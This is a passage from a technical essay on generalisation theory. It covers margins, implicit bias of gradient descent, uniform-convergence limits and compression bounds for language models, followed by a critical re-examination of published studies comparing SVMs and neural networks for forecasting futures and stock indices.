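Supporters of SRM can reasonably reply that Belkin and colleagues measured capacity by counting parameters, which Vapnik had long argued against. If capacity is measured by the length of the weight vector instead, the machine at the peak of the error curve is the most complex, and the largest machines are simple again. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features and keeps its weight vector short, so it starts at the far right of the curve, where the errors were lowest. On this reading, double descent supports the margin idea and refutes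 only parameter counting. Belkin and colleagues say margin theory is related to their explanation, but they add that it doesn't cover regression and did not predict the second descent.

Kernel machines can also fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues solved for the shortest weight vector in a kernel's feature space that reproduces every MNIST training label. The test error was 1.2%, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for plain SVMs in the 1990s, and adding a penalty did not improve it. Belkin, Ma and Mandal found in 2018 that kernel machines can predict almost as well as possible even after fitting heavily corrupted labels.

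Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against using weight length as the measure. When they preprocessed the digits with a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6%, but the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. This is not quite a fair test, because the bounds for SVMs use the length of the weights multiplied by the length of the feature vectors, and they reported only the length of the weights.

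### Gradient descent and the widest margin

The networks' training objective did not explicitly favour short weights or wide margins, but gradient descent can favour short weights without being designed to. In least squares with fixed features, gradient descent starting from zero adds multiples of the training inputs at every step, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the shortest weight vector that does.

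For classification, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a result that bears directly on the comparison with SVMs. Suppose a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent on the exponential loss, with no penalty:

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)

If a plane can separate the training data, this sum has no minimum, because longer weights always lower it. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin plane, which an SVM finds when it allows no slack.

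Each step adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights in proportion to exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). If one point has an output of 5 and another has an output of 10, the point nearer the plane contributes about 150 times as much as the other. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 10 and 20, and the nearer point contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the points closest to the plane matter, and the weight vector becomes a sum of support vectors.

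The conditions are fairly strict. The classifier must be linear in fixed features, with any threshold treated as the weight on a constant feature, and the training data must be separable. The loss must have an exponential tail, like the exponential loss or the logistic loss that most classification networks use. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) adds that the starting point makes no difference and that the step size must be small enough. Convergence is extremely slow. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total.

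A classifier can predict well long before it gets there. According to *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020), if the source of the data is itself separable with margin γ, the expected error after T steps on ℓ examples is at most of the order of

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²ℓ)

In the running example γ is 0.25, so with 1,000 examples the second term is 1.6%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Vapnik's average guarantee for a separating SVM is also 1.6%. The first term becomes just as small after 1,000 steps.

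Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output the larger of zero and their input) are homogeneous if they have no thresholds. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites their finding that margins kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted the training data. The theorem is weaker for networks because it applies only once the training loss is low, and the point that training leads to meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the widest margin available.

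This considerably weakens the contrast between the third and fourth premises. A method that only lowers training error can move towards the maximum-margin solution that people praised SVMs for finding. But this does not by itself guarantee good generalisation, because the width of the margin still depends on the data. With enough features, any training set is separable, even one with random labels. Gradient descent also moves towards the widest available margin in that case, but the classifier it finds is useless on new data.

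### Whether uniform convergence can explain it

After the random-label experiment, theorists derived many bounds from the size of a trained network's weights, as Bartlett had. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several of these. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the networks made about a third as many errors, but the bounds were more than six times as high. The weights had moved further from their starting values to fit the extra examples. These networks updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

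Loose constants could not make a bound move in the wrong direction, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the fault in uniform convergence itself. Their clearest example is a linear classifier whose inputs each have a small part that reveals the label and a long part, with D coordinates, that is pure Gaussian noise. The classifier learns both parts in one pass of gradient descent. The useful part contributes 4 to the output, always with the right sign. On a training point, the noise contributes about 32 more because the classifier has memorised it. On a new point, the noise is unrelated to the training set and contributes about 1 in either direction if D is 1,000 times the training set size, m. The classifier therefore misclassifies about one new point in 25,000.

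Flipping the sign of the noise in every training point changes the output to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole flipped data set wrong. The flipped set is exactly as likely a sample as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetrical. A uniform bound has to hold for all but a small share of samples, and the excluded samples must be the same for every function, so it can't exclude each classifier's own flipped set. The largest gap between training error and expected risk is therefore nearly 1. This is true even if the bound covers only the functions that the algorithm actually produces, all of which predict almost perfectly.

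This problem also applies to SVMs. Every training point in the example is a support vector with nearly the same weight, so an SVM would choose almost the same plane. The capacity term in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound is about 3.8 for any number of training points.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training points.

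They acknowledge limits to their argument. It covers two-sided convergence, and in their example the error on the flipped sample is far above the expected risk, which is the harmless direction. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved in 1989 that the consistency of ERM depends only on gaps in the other direction, where the empirical error is below the expected risk. A purely one-sided theory might therefore avoid the problem, although the existing tools are two-sided in effect. The result also does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks with weight decay. It is compatible with the older theorem that learning is possible under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a condition can be necessary for all distributions together and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

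### Guarantees for language models

Bounds that come out below the error of guessing do exist for large networks. Most of them measure how far one can compress the network. Fix a code for describing networks before training, and let k be the number of bits it needs for the trained one. Instead of dividing the permitted failure rate η equally among all functions, as in the ordinary union bound, give each function a share of 2^−k. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for losses between 0 and 1,

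expected risk ≤ training error + √[(k·ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2ℓ)]

A network that can be described in few bits has a good guarantee on its test error, however large the set of networks it was chosen from. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this guarantee to probability distributions over networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used one to get a meaningful bound for a small MNIST network whose weights were drawn at random from a learned distribution.

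A language model with seven billion weights at 2 bits each takes 14 billion bits, so the square root falls to 0.1 only with about 485 billion examples. Such models do train on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but tokens in a text are not independent draws, and the proofs have to allow for that. Lotfi and colleagues used this general approach in 2024 to obtain a meaningful bound for the language model LLaMA 2. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the bound holds for a version compressed to 2 bits per weight and may not hold for the original. This difficulty arises in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, where deleting the memorised noise from the trained classifier gives a simple one with a good bound, but no uniform bound can then be carried over to the classifier that training produced.

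*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives figures for two models, based on how many internal features each one uses. Loss is measured in bits per token, and lower is better.

| Model | Measured loss | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
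| Gemma-2B | 6.43 (6.44 with 32,000) | 13.60 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

A loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, and 14.84 bits to choosing among about 29,000. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the guarantee is better than guessing uniformly. It is also tighter for the larger model, which one would not expect from counting parameters. But it is still far from the model's actual performance, and GPT-2 Small was already seven years old.

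Guarantees are easier to get when the user keeps the model fixed and only chooses a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts. The standard union bound over all of them gives a capacity term of about 0.33 with 1,000 examples, but more than 1 with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens such bounds by assigning more likely prompts a larger share of the bound's allowed failure probability in advance.

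Yann LeCun, Vapnik's former department head at Bell Labs, said in 2014 that every bound was "terrible and useless in practice (including SVM bounds)", and that everyone sensible chose models by validation (collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*). He also called margin maximisation just another name for penalising the squared weights. The newer bounds have not changed how people choose models, but they weaken the case that theory has nothing to offer on large networks. Bounds based on compressibility are at least lower than the error rate of random guessing, which bounds based on the VC dimension never were for networks of this size.

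### The bets of 1995

Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs group in which both SVMs and convolutional networks were developed, made two bets with Vapnik in 1995. Geoffrey Hinton showed the document recording them in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically, with conditions and bounds, why big networks trained by back-propagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would still win if he worked it out himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

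Hinton thought both men were wrong. In his view, networks had been held back by computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and poorly chosen starting weights, rather than by the lack of a theory. LeCun went further in a 2026 interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* He said that although networks performed well, researchers had dropped them for methods whose theory was easier, and called this "completely wrong methodologically".

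Hinton said it makes sense to try an SVM on problems with fewer than a hundred or so inputs, a lot of noise and little structure, because ordinary neural networks are not especially good at separating structure from noise in such cases. He contrasted these problems with ones like vision and speech, where the data have a great deal of structure and noise is not the main difficulty. A forecaster with a dozen indicators and a few years of daily prices has the kind of problem for which he suggested an SVM.

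## The experiments of Cao and Tay on futures and the S&P 500

Lijuan Cao and Francis Tay, engineers at the National University of Singapore, worked on the kind of problem for which Hinton later recommended an SVM. Between 2001 and 2003 they published several studies of futures prices and of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These studies became standard evidence in finance that SRM gives better forecasts. The SVM usually beat the back-propagation network, but many of its forecasts were worse than predicting the average, and Cao and Tay found no significant difference between the SVM and a regularised network.

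### What the forecasts had to predict

The studies share most of their design. The target is the percentage change in price over the next five trading days. Tay and Cao, in *e-Descending Support Vector Machines for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, explain that a shorter horizon would lead to too much trading and too many costs, while price patterns do not last long enough for a much longer one. They smooth the price before calculating the change. If p(i) is the three-day exponential moving average of the closing price on day i, the target is

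100 × (p(i+5) − p(i)) / p(i)

The five basic inputs are the percentage changes over the past 5, 10, 15 and 20 days and the closing price minus its 15-day moving average. Cao and Tay replaced values more than two standard deviations from the mean with the value at that limit, and rescaled all the data to the range −0.9 to 0.9.

Their main measure of accuracy is the normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which divides the mean squared error by the variance of the target. Always predicting the average of the test period gives a score of about 1, so a score above 1 means the forecasts were worse than a constant. This is a slightly harsh standard, because nobody knows that average in advance.

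In another way, though, an NMSE of 1 is too easy to beat. A smoothed price lags behind the actual one. If the price closes at 102 when its average is 100, the average will climb to 101.94 within five days even if the price stays at 102. Suppose that daily price changes are independent and equally variable, so that nobody can forecast the price itself. With the usual smoothing formula, which gives the latest price half the weight, the variance of this catching up is 0.31 times that of a daily change, and the variance of the unpredictable part of the target is 3.40 times. A forecaster who knows recent prices can therefore explain 0.31/3.71, or 8.4%, of the target's variance and get an NMSE of about 0.92. The best linear combination of the five inputs gets about 0.93. An NMSE of 0.92 or 0.93 is therefore no evidence that a method can predict prices.

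Their measure of directional accuracy, which they call directional symmetry, is also easy to misread. It counts how often the forecast and actual five-day changes move in the same direction from one day to the next. Moving the five-day window forward by a day drops today's return, which the forecaster already knows, and adds the return five days ahead. If returns are random, the added return has the opposite sign to today's half of the time, and the five-day change then always moves against today's return. The other half of the time, it is equally likely to move either way. A forecast that falls whenever the price has just risen, and rises whenever it has just fallen, will therefore be right about three times in four, with no ability to predict prices. Chen, Shih and Wu (2006) report in *Comparison of support-vector machines and back propagation neural networks* that a simple autoregression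 scored between 74% and 77% on this measure for six Asian indices. Scores near 50% are poor by that standard, although neither SVMs nor networks are trained to maximise it.

### The S&P 500 study

Cao and Tay trained on about 500 days from 1993 and 1994 and tested on about 200 days from 1995. The SVM had a Gaussian kernel of width 0.015, with C = 10 and ε = 0.001. They compared it with a back-propagation network that had one hidden layer of about 15 units and no weight penalty. They reported the network's results after 800 passes through the training data, before its test error had started to rise, and again after 8,000 passes. They ran both models with the five basic inputs, then again with three more added: a trend indicator, a measure based on trading volume, and volatility.

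| Inputs | Method | NMSE, training | NMSE, test | Directional accuracy, training | Directional accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SVM | 0.0001 | 1.4383 | 95.59% | 47.72% |
| 5 | Network, 800 passes | 0.9144 | 1.4446 | 51.70% | 49.24% |
| 5 | Network, 8,000 passes | 0.8273 | 1.6937 | 53.10% | 49.75% |
| 8 | SVM | 0.0004 | 1.6762 | 95.19% | 46.23% |
| 8 | Network, 800 passes | 0.8577 | 2.1592 | 55.51% | 41.23% |
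| 8 | Network, 8,000 passes | 0.4195 | 4.4260 | 59.12% | 38.31–39.20% |

In the last row, 39.20% is the figure for all test days and 38.31% the figure for predicted falls alone.

With five inputs, the SVM's test NMSE was 0.006 lower than the early-stopped network's, a difference of less than half a percent. Its directional accuracy was the lowest of the three, but the gap was small, at 94 correct days out of 197 against 97 and 98 for the others. Every test NMSE was well above 1. Cao and Tay concluded that "SVMs forecast far better than BP", and they gave SRM as the reason. They also listed higher directional accuracy among the SVM's advantages, which is true only with eight inputs.

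The training figures are even harder to reconcile with the argument. The SVM's training NMSE of 0.0001 (0.001 in the paper's text) means that it reproduced its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. If SVMs did better through capacity control, the network should have had the larger gap between training and test error. But the SVM had the largest gap, at 1.44, compared with 0.53 for the early-stopped network and 0.87 for the network trained longer, so it overfitted most by the usual definition.

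The kernel width is the likely cause. The inputs run from −0.9 to 0.9, so a width of 0.015 makes the kernel close to zero between most pairs of days. Burges used this situation to prove that an SVM's VC dimension can be infinite. The machine can correct its forecast for each training day separately, but for a new day unlike any of them it forecasts little more than the constant b. It behaves much like the memorising classifier of von Luxburg and Schölkopf.

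A nearly constant forecast would have done about as well on these data. The S&P 500 rose by about a third in 1995, after gaining only about 5% over the two training years. By a rough calculation, always forecasting the training average would have given an NMSE of around 1.3. Cao and Tay's own results also provide evidence for this. When they varied C from 0.0001 to 1,000, the test error stayed between 1.25 and 1.60. At the lowest value of C, the forecast is almost flat, because the 500 training days together can move it by at most 0.05 on the rescaled axis.

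Cao and Tay took this to mean that C has little impact. But the scores varied by 0.35, more than fifty times the difference between the SVM and the early-stopped network. Some were well below the reported 1.4383, so a different C would have helped the SVM, but the study had no validation set for finding it. Cao and Tay chose the kernel width because it gave the best results, and they describe the figures in their tables as the best they obtained. The test scores therefore probably make both methods look somewhat better than they are.

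The results with eight inputs are better evidence for the SVM. Its test NMSE was 22% below that of the early-stopped network, and its directional accuracy was five percentage points higher. The network trained for 8,000 passes did very badly, while the SVM needed no decision about when to stop. This is a practical advantage for a user who is unsure which inputs to include. However, the three extra inputs made every method worse, and a method whose predictions stay close to a constant is harmed less by irrelevant inputs. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the network. Cao and Tay's own rule of at most one weight for every five training examples allows 16 hidden units with five inputs but only 11 with eight, and they used about 15 in both cases.

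### The futures contracts

In *Application of support vector machines in financial time series forecasting*, the comparison that later authors cite most often, Tay and Cao (2001) tested an SVM against a back-propagation network on five futures contracts. They reported that the SVM was better on NMSE, mean absolute error, directional symmetry and weighted directional symmetry, which also accounts for the size of the errors. Chen and colleagues later applied much the same design to Asian indices and found no consistent winner.

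Two papers from 2002 report the SVM's scores on individual contracts. Both propose improving the SVM by giving recent data more influence, on the assumption that the relationship between past and future prices gradually changes. Neither includes a neural network, but their baseline results show how well a standard SVM could predict.

In the *Neurocomputing* paper, Tay and Cao used futures on the S&P 500, on 30-year US government bonds and on 10-year German government bonds. For each contract, they used 907 days for training, then 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They chose C, ε and the kernel width on the validation data, which avoids a major weakness of the S&P 500 study.

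Their modified SVM replaces the single price C with one that rises over the training period. In the version that worked best, the price for errors on day i of n is

Cᵢ = C / (1 + exp(a − 2ai/n))

When a is zero, every day has the same weight. As a grows, the weights on the older half of the data approach zero and those on the newer half approach C. Tay and Cao also used the validation data to choose the value of a. As a check, they reversed the weights to favour the oldest days, and separately trained a standard SVM without the most recent 200 training days.

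| Futures contract | Standard SVM | Recent days weighted more | Oldest days weighted more | Latest 200 days left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.9353 | 0.8850 | 1.0198 | 0.9420 |
| US 30-year bond | 1.0115 | 0.9881 | 1.0502 | 1.0375 |
| German 10-year bond | 1.1114 | 1.0694 | 1.1867 | 1.1484 |

The scores on the test data have the same order for all three contracts, which is reasonable evidence that recent data were more useful. The three results are not fully independent, because the two bond contracts cover almost the same period, from May 1991 to October 1995, and bond markets tend to move together.

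The standard SVM did worse than predicting the average on both bonds. Its score of 0.9353 on the S&P 500 is about what the five inputs would achieve on a random walk, because the target is smoothed. Weighting recent days more heavily lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.05, and only the S&P 500 score then fell below 0.92. Even that difference is uncertain, because the five-day changes overlap and 200 test days contain only about 40 separate five-day periods.

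Tay and Cao kept the penalty on the weights and changed only the training-error term. They took the improvement as a sign that this term is important in an SVM. The gain came from knowledge about the data, which a neural network could also use. Apostolos-Paul Refenes and colleagues had already trained a back-propagation network with heavier penalties on recent errors in 1997, and Tay and Cao took their weighting formula from that work.

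The second paper changes the tolerance instead. On day i of ℓ, errors are free up to

εᵢ = ε(1 + exp(p − 2pi/ℓ)) / 2

so the SVM has to follow recent days closely but may miss older ones by more. Tay and Cao first tried this on simulated sine waves whose size or average level changed over time, where it clearly helped. They then applied it to five contracts, adding 10-year US government bonds and the French CAC 40 stock index to the three above. A genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly combining and altering the better candidates, selected the inputs from a list of 20.

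| Futures contract | Standard SVM | Tighter tolerance on recent days |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.8407 | 0.8368 |
| US 30-year bond | 0.9465 | 0.9040 |
| US 10-year bond | 0.9664 | 0.9608 |
| German 10-year bond | 0.8988 | 0.8765 |
| CAC 40 | 1.0130 | 0.9818 |

The modified version was better on every contract, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided paired t-test. The standard SVM's scores average 0.93, which is again close to what smoothing alone makes possible. Only the scores for the S&P 500 and the German bond are below 0.92.

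Three of the contracts appear in both papers, with the same dates and the same division into training, validation and test data. On the German bond, the standard SVM's NMSE was 1.1114 with the five basic inputs and 0.8988 with the selected ones. This difference of 0.21 is four times the largest gain from either modification. Someone comparing an SVM from one paper with a network from another could therefore easily mistake the effect of the inputs for a difference between methods.

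### A regularised network as a control

The strongest of these experiments is in Cao and Tay's 2003 paper, *Support Vector Machine with Adaptive Parameters in Financial Time Series Forecasting*. They again used five futures contracts, but with a walk-forward design. They trained on 1,000 days, chose the settings on the next 200 and tested on the 200 after that, then moved the whole window forward and repeated the process. They used early stopping for the back-propagation network.

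The paper also included a regularised radial basis function network. Each hidden unit of such a network responds most strongly to inputs near its own centre, and the output is a weighted sum of these responses:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−‖x − cⱼ‖²/2σ²)

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel computes a function of the same form as the network's, apart from a constant, with its support vectors as the centres. Both methods penalise large weights, and they differ mainly in the loss, which is squared error for the network.

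The SVM had the lowest test NMSE on four of the five contracts. It was significantly better than the back-propagation network at the 5% level, but not significantly different from the regularised network. Cao and Tay explained that the SVM and the regularised network both minimise a regularised risk, whereas back-propagation minimises only the training error.

This control matters more than any other result in the series. An SVM differs from a back-propagation network in its penalty, its loss, its type of hidden unit and the uniqueness of its solution, so without the third method a reader could credit the SVM's success to any of these. Most readers credited SRM, which they thought only SVMs provided. The regularised network forecast about as well as the SVM, though it has no ε-insensitive loss and no maximum margin. The most natural explanation is that regularisation produced most of the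 benefit, which is consistent with Cao and Tay's own account. One would also expect this from the theory for regression, since the bound that Evgeniou and colleagues derived is the same for both losses.

With only five contracts, a t-test can miss a moderate difference, so the SVM may have had a small advantage that the experiment could not detect. Its lowest score on four of the five contracts is compatible with such an advantage. The two better methods share Gaussian units as well as a penalty, and the units may account for part of their success. A back-propagation network with weight decay, tuned on the same validation data, would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the units. Cao and Tay's description of back-propagation as minimising only the training error does not quite fit their own network, because early stopping also limits capacity.

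The 2003 paper also corrected the earlier impression that an SVM's settings hardly matter. The SVM overfitted when the kernel was too narrow or C was too large, and it fitted even the training data poorly when the kernel was too wide or C was too small. In the S&P 500 study, Cao and Tay had varied C and ε but reported no test of the kernel width. If the kernel was already so narrow that the SVM gave new days an almost constant forecast, changing C could not make much difference, and the apparent robustness would have been a result of overfitting.

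## Forecasting the direction of stock indices

Other groups soon tested SVMs on stock indices, and several forecast only whether the index would rise or fall. The hit ratio, the share of these forecasts that are correct, is easier to interpret than Cao and Tay's directional symmetry because guessing scores about 50%. In two early, much-cited studies the SVM outperformed the other methods, but the margins were too small to rule out chance. Later comparisons gave mixed results, and hardly any varied a method's capacity while holding everything else constant.

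### Kim's test on the Korean index

Kim forecast the daily direction of the KOSPI, the main Korean stock index, using 2,928 trading days from 1989 to 1998. His 12 inputs were summaries of recent prices called technical indicators, such as the index relative to its five-day average. He held out 581 days, about a fifth of the sample. He compared the SVM with a nearest-neighbour method and a back-propagation network that had one hidden layer.

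Kim tried 30 settings for the SVM (five kernel widths and six values of C) and nine for the network (three sizes and three training lengths). The table shows some of the SVM results and all the results for the other two methods. The kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ²), so a small σ² means a narrow kernel.

| Method and setting | Training days right | Hold-out days right |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, σ² = 1, C = 1 | 82.96% | 305 (52.50%) |
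| SVM, σ² = 1, C = 100 | 100% | 293 (50.43%) |
| SVM, σ² = 25, C = 1 | 59.01% | 319 (54.91%) |
| SVM, σ² = 25, C = 78 | 64.75% | 336 (57.83%) |
| SVM, σ² = 100, C = 100 | 59.87% | 329 (56.63%) |
| Network, 24 hidden units, 50 or 100 passes | 58.52% | 318 (54.73%) |
| Network, 12 hidden units, 50 or 100 passes | 58.64% | 310 (53.36%) |
| Network, 6 hidden units, or any size after 200 passes | 58.16% | 307 (52.84%) |
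| Nearest neighbours | – | 302 (51.98%) |

Some details of the experiment are unclear. The text gives 2,347 training days, which is the whole sample minus the hold-out, but the training scores in the tables are all out of 1,637. Kim does not account for the other 710 days, which would have made a good validation set. He also reports identical results for every number of neighbours from one to five, which is hard to explain if the neighbours voted.

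The SVM's best score beat the network's best by 18 days out of 581. To judge such a lead, Kim used the McNemar test, which looks only at the days on which two methods disagree. Let b be the number of days on which only the SVM was right, and c the number on which only the network was right. If the methods are equally accurate, b and c should differ only as much as heads and tails do for a fair coin. The test statistic is

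(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Kim's value was 1.642. Since b − c is 18, b + c must be 176, so the SVM alone was right on 97 days and the network alone on 79. A fair coin tossed 176 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five, which is Kim's p-value of 0.200. The SVM's lead of 34 days over nearest neighbours was significant (p = 0.031), and the network's lead of 16 days over nearest neighbours was not (p = 0.347).

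A lead that is not significant may still be real. If an SVM is truly three percentage points more accurate than a network, and the two disagree as often as they did here, a test needs about 2,500 hold-out days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Kim had less than a quarter of that number.

### Choosing settings on the hold-out set

Kim chose the settings for both the SVM and the network by their scores on the 581 hold-out days, then reported those same scores. Such scores are too high on average, because the choice favours whichever settings happened to suit those days, and the McNemar test does not correct for this.

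The bias depends on how many settings are tried and how differently they behave. The standard error of a hit ratio over 581 days is 2.1 percentage points. If 30 settings were equally accurate and made independent errors, the best would score about 4.2 points too high on average. The network's nine settings gave only three distinct hold-out scores, and the best of three would score about 1.8 points too high. With independent errors, the extra settings alone could therefore give one of two equally good methods a lead of about 2.5 points, most of the 3.1 points Kim observed.

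Kim's SVM settings were far from independent, so the real bias from selection was smaller, and the full results give some idea of its size. Excluding those with the narrowest kernel, whose training scores already suggest overfitting, the other 24 SVMs averaged 56.3% on the hold-out, 1.5 points below the best. The nine networks averaged 53.4%, 1.4 points below their best. All but one of the 24 SVMs also beat the best network. Selection thus seems to have raised both scores by about the same amount, and it explains little of the gap between them. This is the strongest evidence for the SVM in Kim's data, but it doesn't make the gap significant, because all 24 SVMs were tested on the same 581 days, and a run of days that suited one of them probably suited the others.

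Choosing the settings by training error would have given much worse results. With the narrowest kernel and C at 55 or more, the SVM classified every training day correctly but only 50.4% to 50.8% of the hold-out days, about the same as guessing. Even setting C to 1 did little to prevent this overfitting, which Kim had written was unlikely to occur with an SVM.

He suggested that SRM may explain the SVM's lead, which would imply that the network's score fell more between training and hold-out data. It fell less, from 58.5% to 54.7% for the best network, compared with 64.8% to 57.8% for the best SVM. The network underfitted. After the longest training, networks with 6, 12 and 24 hidden units all got the same number of training days right, which suggests that they had settled on nearly the same simple rule. Overfitting could not cause this, but a poor local minimum or badly chosen step sizes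 could.

Part of the SVM's small advantage may have come from the kind of rule it learned rather than from how closely it fit the training data. SVMs with training scores between 57% and 59%, similar to the networks', were right on 317 to 331 hold-out days, compared with 307 to 318 for the networks. Kim gives no score for a naive forecast, such as always predicting the more common direction, so it is unclear how much of the SVM's 57.83% accuracy reflects skill.

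### The weekly Nikkei study

In *Forecasting stock market movement direction with support vector machine* (2005), Huang, Nakamori and Wang predicted whether the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, would rise or fall over the next week. The inputs were the previous week's S&P 500 and yen–dollar exchange rate. According to *Stock Index Predictions with Machine Learning* (2009), a blog post about the study, the sample covered 676 weeks from 1990 to 2002. The post lists hit ratios of 73% for the SVM, 69% for a recurrent back-propagation network, 69% for quadratic discriminant analysis (a classical method that draws a curved boundary), 55% for linear discriminant analysis and 50% for a random walk.

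These scores are far above Kim's, but the SVM's lead over the network is no more convincing. If the hold-out was a fifth of the sample, as in Kim's study, it contained 135 weeks. Each score would then have a standard error of about four points, and the SVM would have been right in about five more weeks than the network. Even if the network was never right when the SVM was wrong, the case most favourable to the SVM, a five-week lead has a p-value of 0.06. With a hold-out of 36 weeks, the lead would be one or two weeks.

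Wang criticised both this study and Kim's for testing in a single period, and said that most published studies tested models on their training data or used small test sets. Notes on the website Reasonable Deviations similarly criticise the Nikkei study's data and describe its experimental design as vague, for example about the parameters of the compared models.

The problem was also a poor test of capacity control. A quadratic boundary in two inputs has six coefficients, so its VC dimension is at most six. With some 540 training weeks, there were about 90 examples per unit of VC dimension. Vapnik called a sample small when this ratio was below 20, so by his account it was sensible here to minimise training error over quadratic rules, and the quadratic method did tie with the network.

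### Six Asian indices

Chen and colleagues' comparison was fairer to the network. They used Tay and Cao's target, the five-day change in a smoothed price, for six indices, and split each series in time order into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They chose the SVM's kernel width and C by cross-validation, and used the validation data to choose the network's number of hidden units and decide when to stop training it. Both methods therefore had some control of capacity, tuned without the test data.

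| Index | NMSE, SVM | NMSE, network | NMSE, autoregression | Directional symmetry, SVM | Directional symmetry, network | Directional symmetry, autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 | 0.945 | 0.929 | 1.302 | 57.9% | 59.0% | 74.8% |
| All Ordinaries (Australia) | 1.354 | 1.339 | 2.043 | 65.3% | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| Hang Seng (Hong Kong) | 0.901 | 1.078 | 1.763 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 76.9% |
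| Straits Times (Singapore) | 0.737 | 0.692 | 1.473 | 55.4% | 54.6% | 75.7% |
| TAIEX (Taiwan) | 0.868 | 0.887 | 1.088 | 55.4% | 52.5% | 74.4% |
| KOSPI | 0.988 | 1.021 | 1.367 | 54.9% | 56.0% | 74.8% |

Each method had the lower NMSE on three of the six indices and the higher directional symmetry on three, though not the same three. Chen and colleagues pointed out that this differed from Tay and Cao's result. We can't rule out a modest difference from six indices, since a simple sign test would be significant only if one method won on all six. But a large and general advantage for SVMs over a network with early stopping should have been visible here.

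The Straits Times index shows the clearest sign of predictability. Both methods scored well below 0.92 on it, which is roughly the score that smoothing alone makes possible on a random walk, and the network did slightly better than the SVM. Neither method scored below 0.92 on the Nikkei.

The autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own latest value, had the worst NMSE on every index, always above 1, but by far the best directional symmetry. Chen and colleagues suggested that it did well on direction because a time-series model emphasises the trend. A simpler explanation is that the target is smoothed and overlapping, so betting against the latest price move can score up to 74.5% even if daily returns are independent and normally distributed.

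An autoregression fitted to the price would make that bet automatically. When the price wanders, the fitted coefficient is usually slightly below one, so the model forecasts a drift back towards the long-run average. The higher the price today, the lower the forecast change. When the price is far from that average, the forecast can also be badly wrong about the size of the change, which fits the poor NMSE. Chen and colleagues do not say which series they fitted, so this explanation is a conjecture. Still, on test periods of roughly 360 to 890 days, the autoregression's scores are about what random returns would produce, and the lower scores of the SVM and the network are no evidence of skill.

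### Istanbul, Frankfurt and New York

In *Predicting direction of stock price index movement using artificial neural networks*, Kara, Boyacioglu and Baykan (2011) found that a neural network outperformed an SVM, the opposite of Kim's ranking. They used ten technical indicators to forecast the daily direction of the Istanbul Stock Exchange's National 100 index, and searched extensively for the best settings of both methods. The network was right 75.74% of the time on average and the SVM 71.52%, a difference they report as significant. The result counts against the claim that SVMs generally do better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capacity control, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

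Hit ratios above 70% for daily direction may also reflect timing, because a high score is easy to get when an indicator includes part of the price move being forecast. In *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Alex Chen, 2026), this overlap is deliberate and openly stated. The task is to forecast whether SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, will close higher than the day before, and the inputs include the opening price on the day being forecast. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was right on 71.09% of the last 800 trading days. Always predicting a rise scored 52.57%, and repeating the previous day's direction scored 50.25%.

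Neither of those baselines uses the opening price. If the overnight move accounts for 38% of the variance of the daily change and does not help predict the move after the open, then guessing that the daily change will have the same direction as the overnight move is right 71% of the time. A model could therefore achieve the score without predicting how prices move after the market opens.

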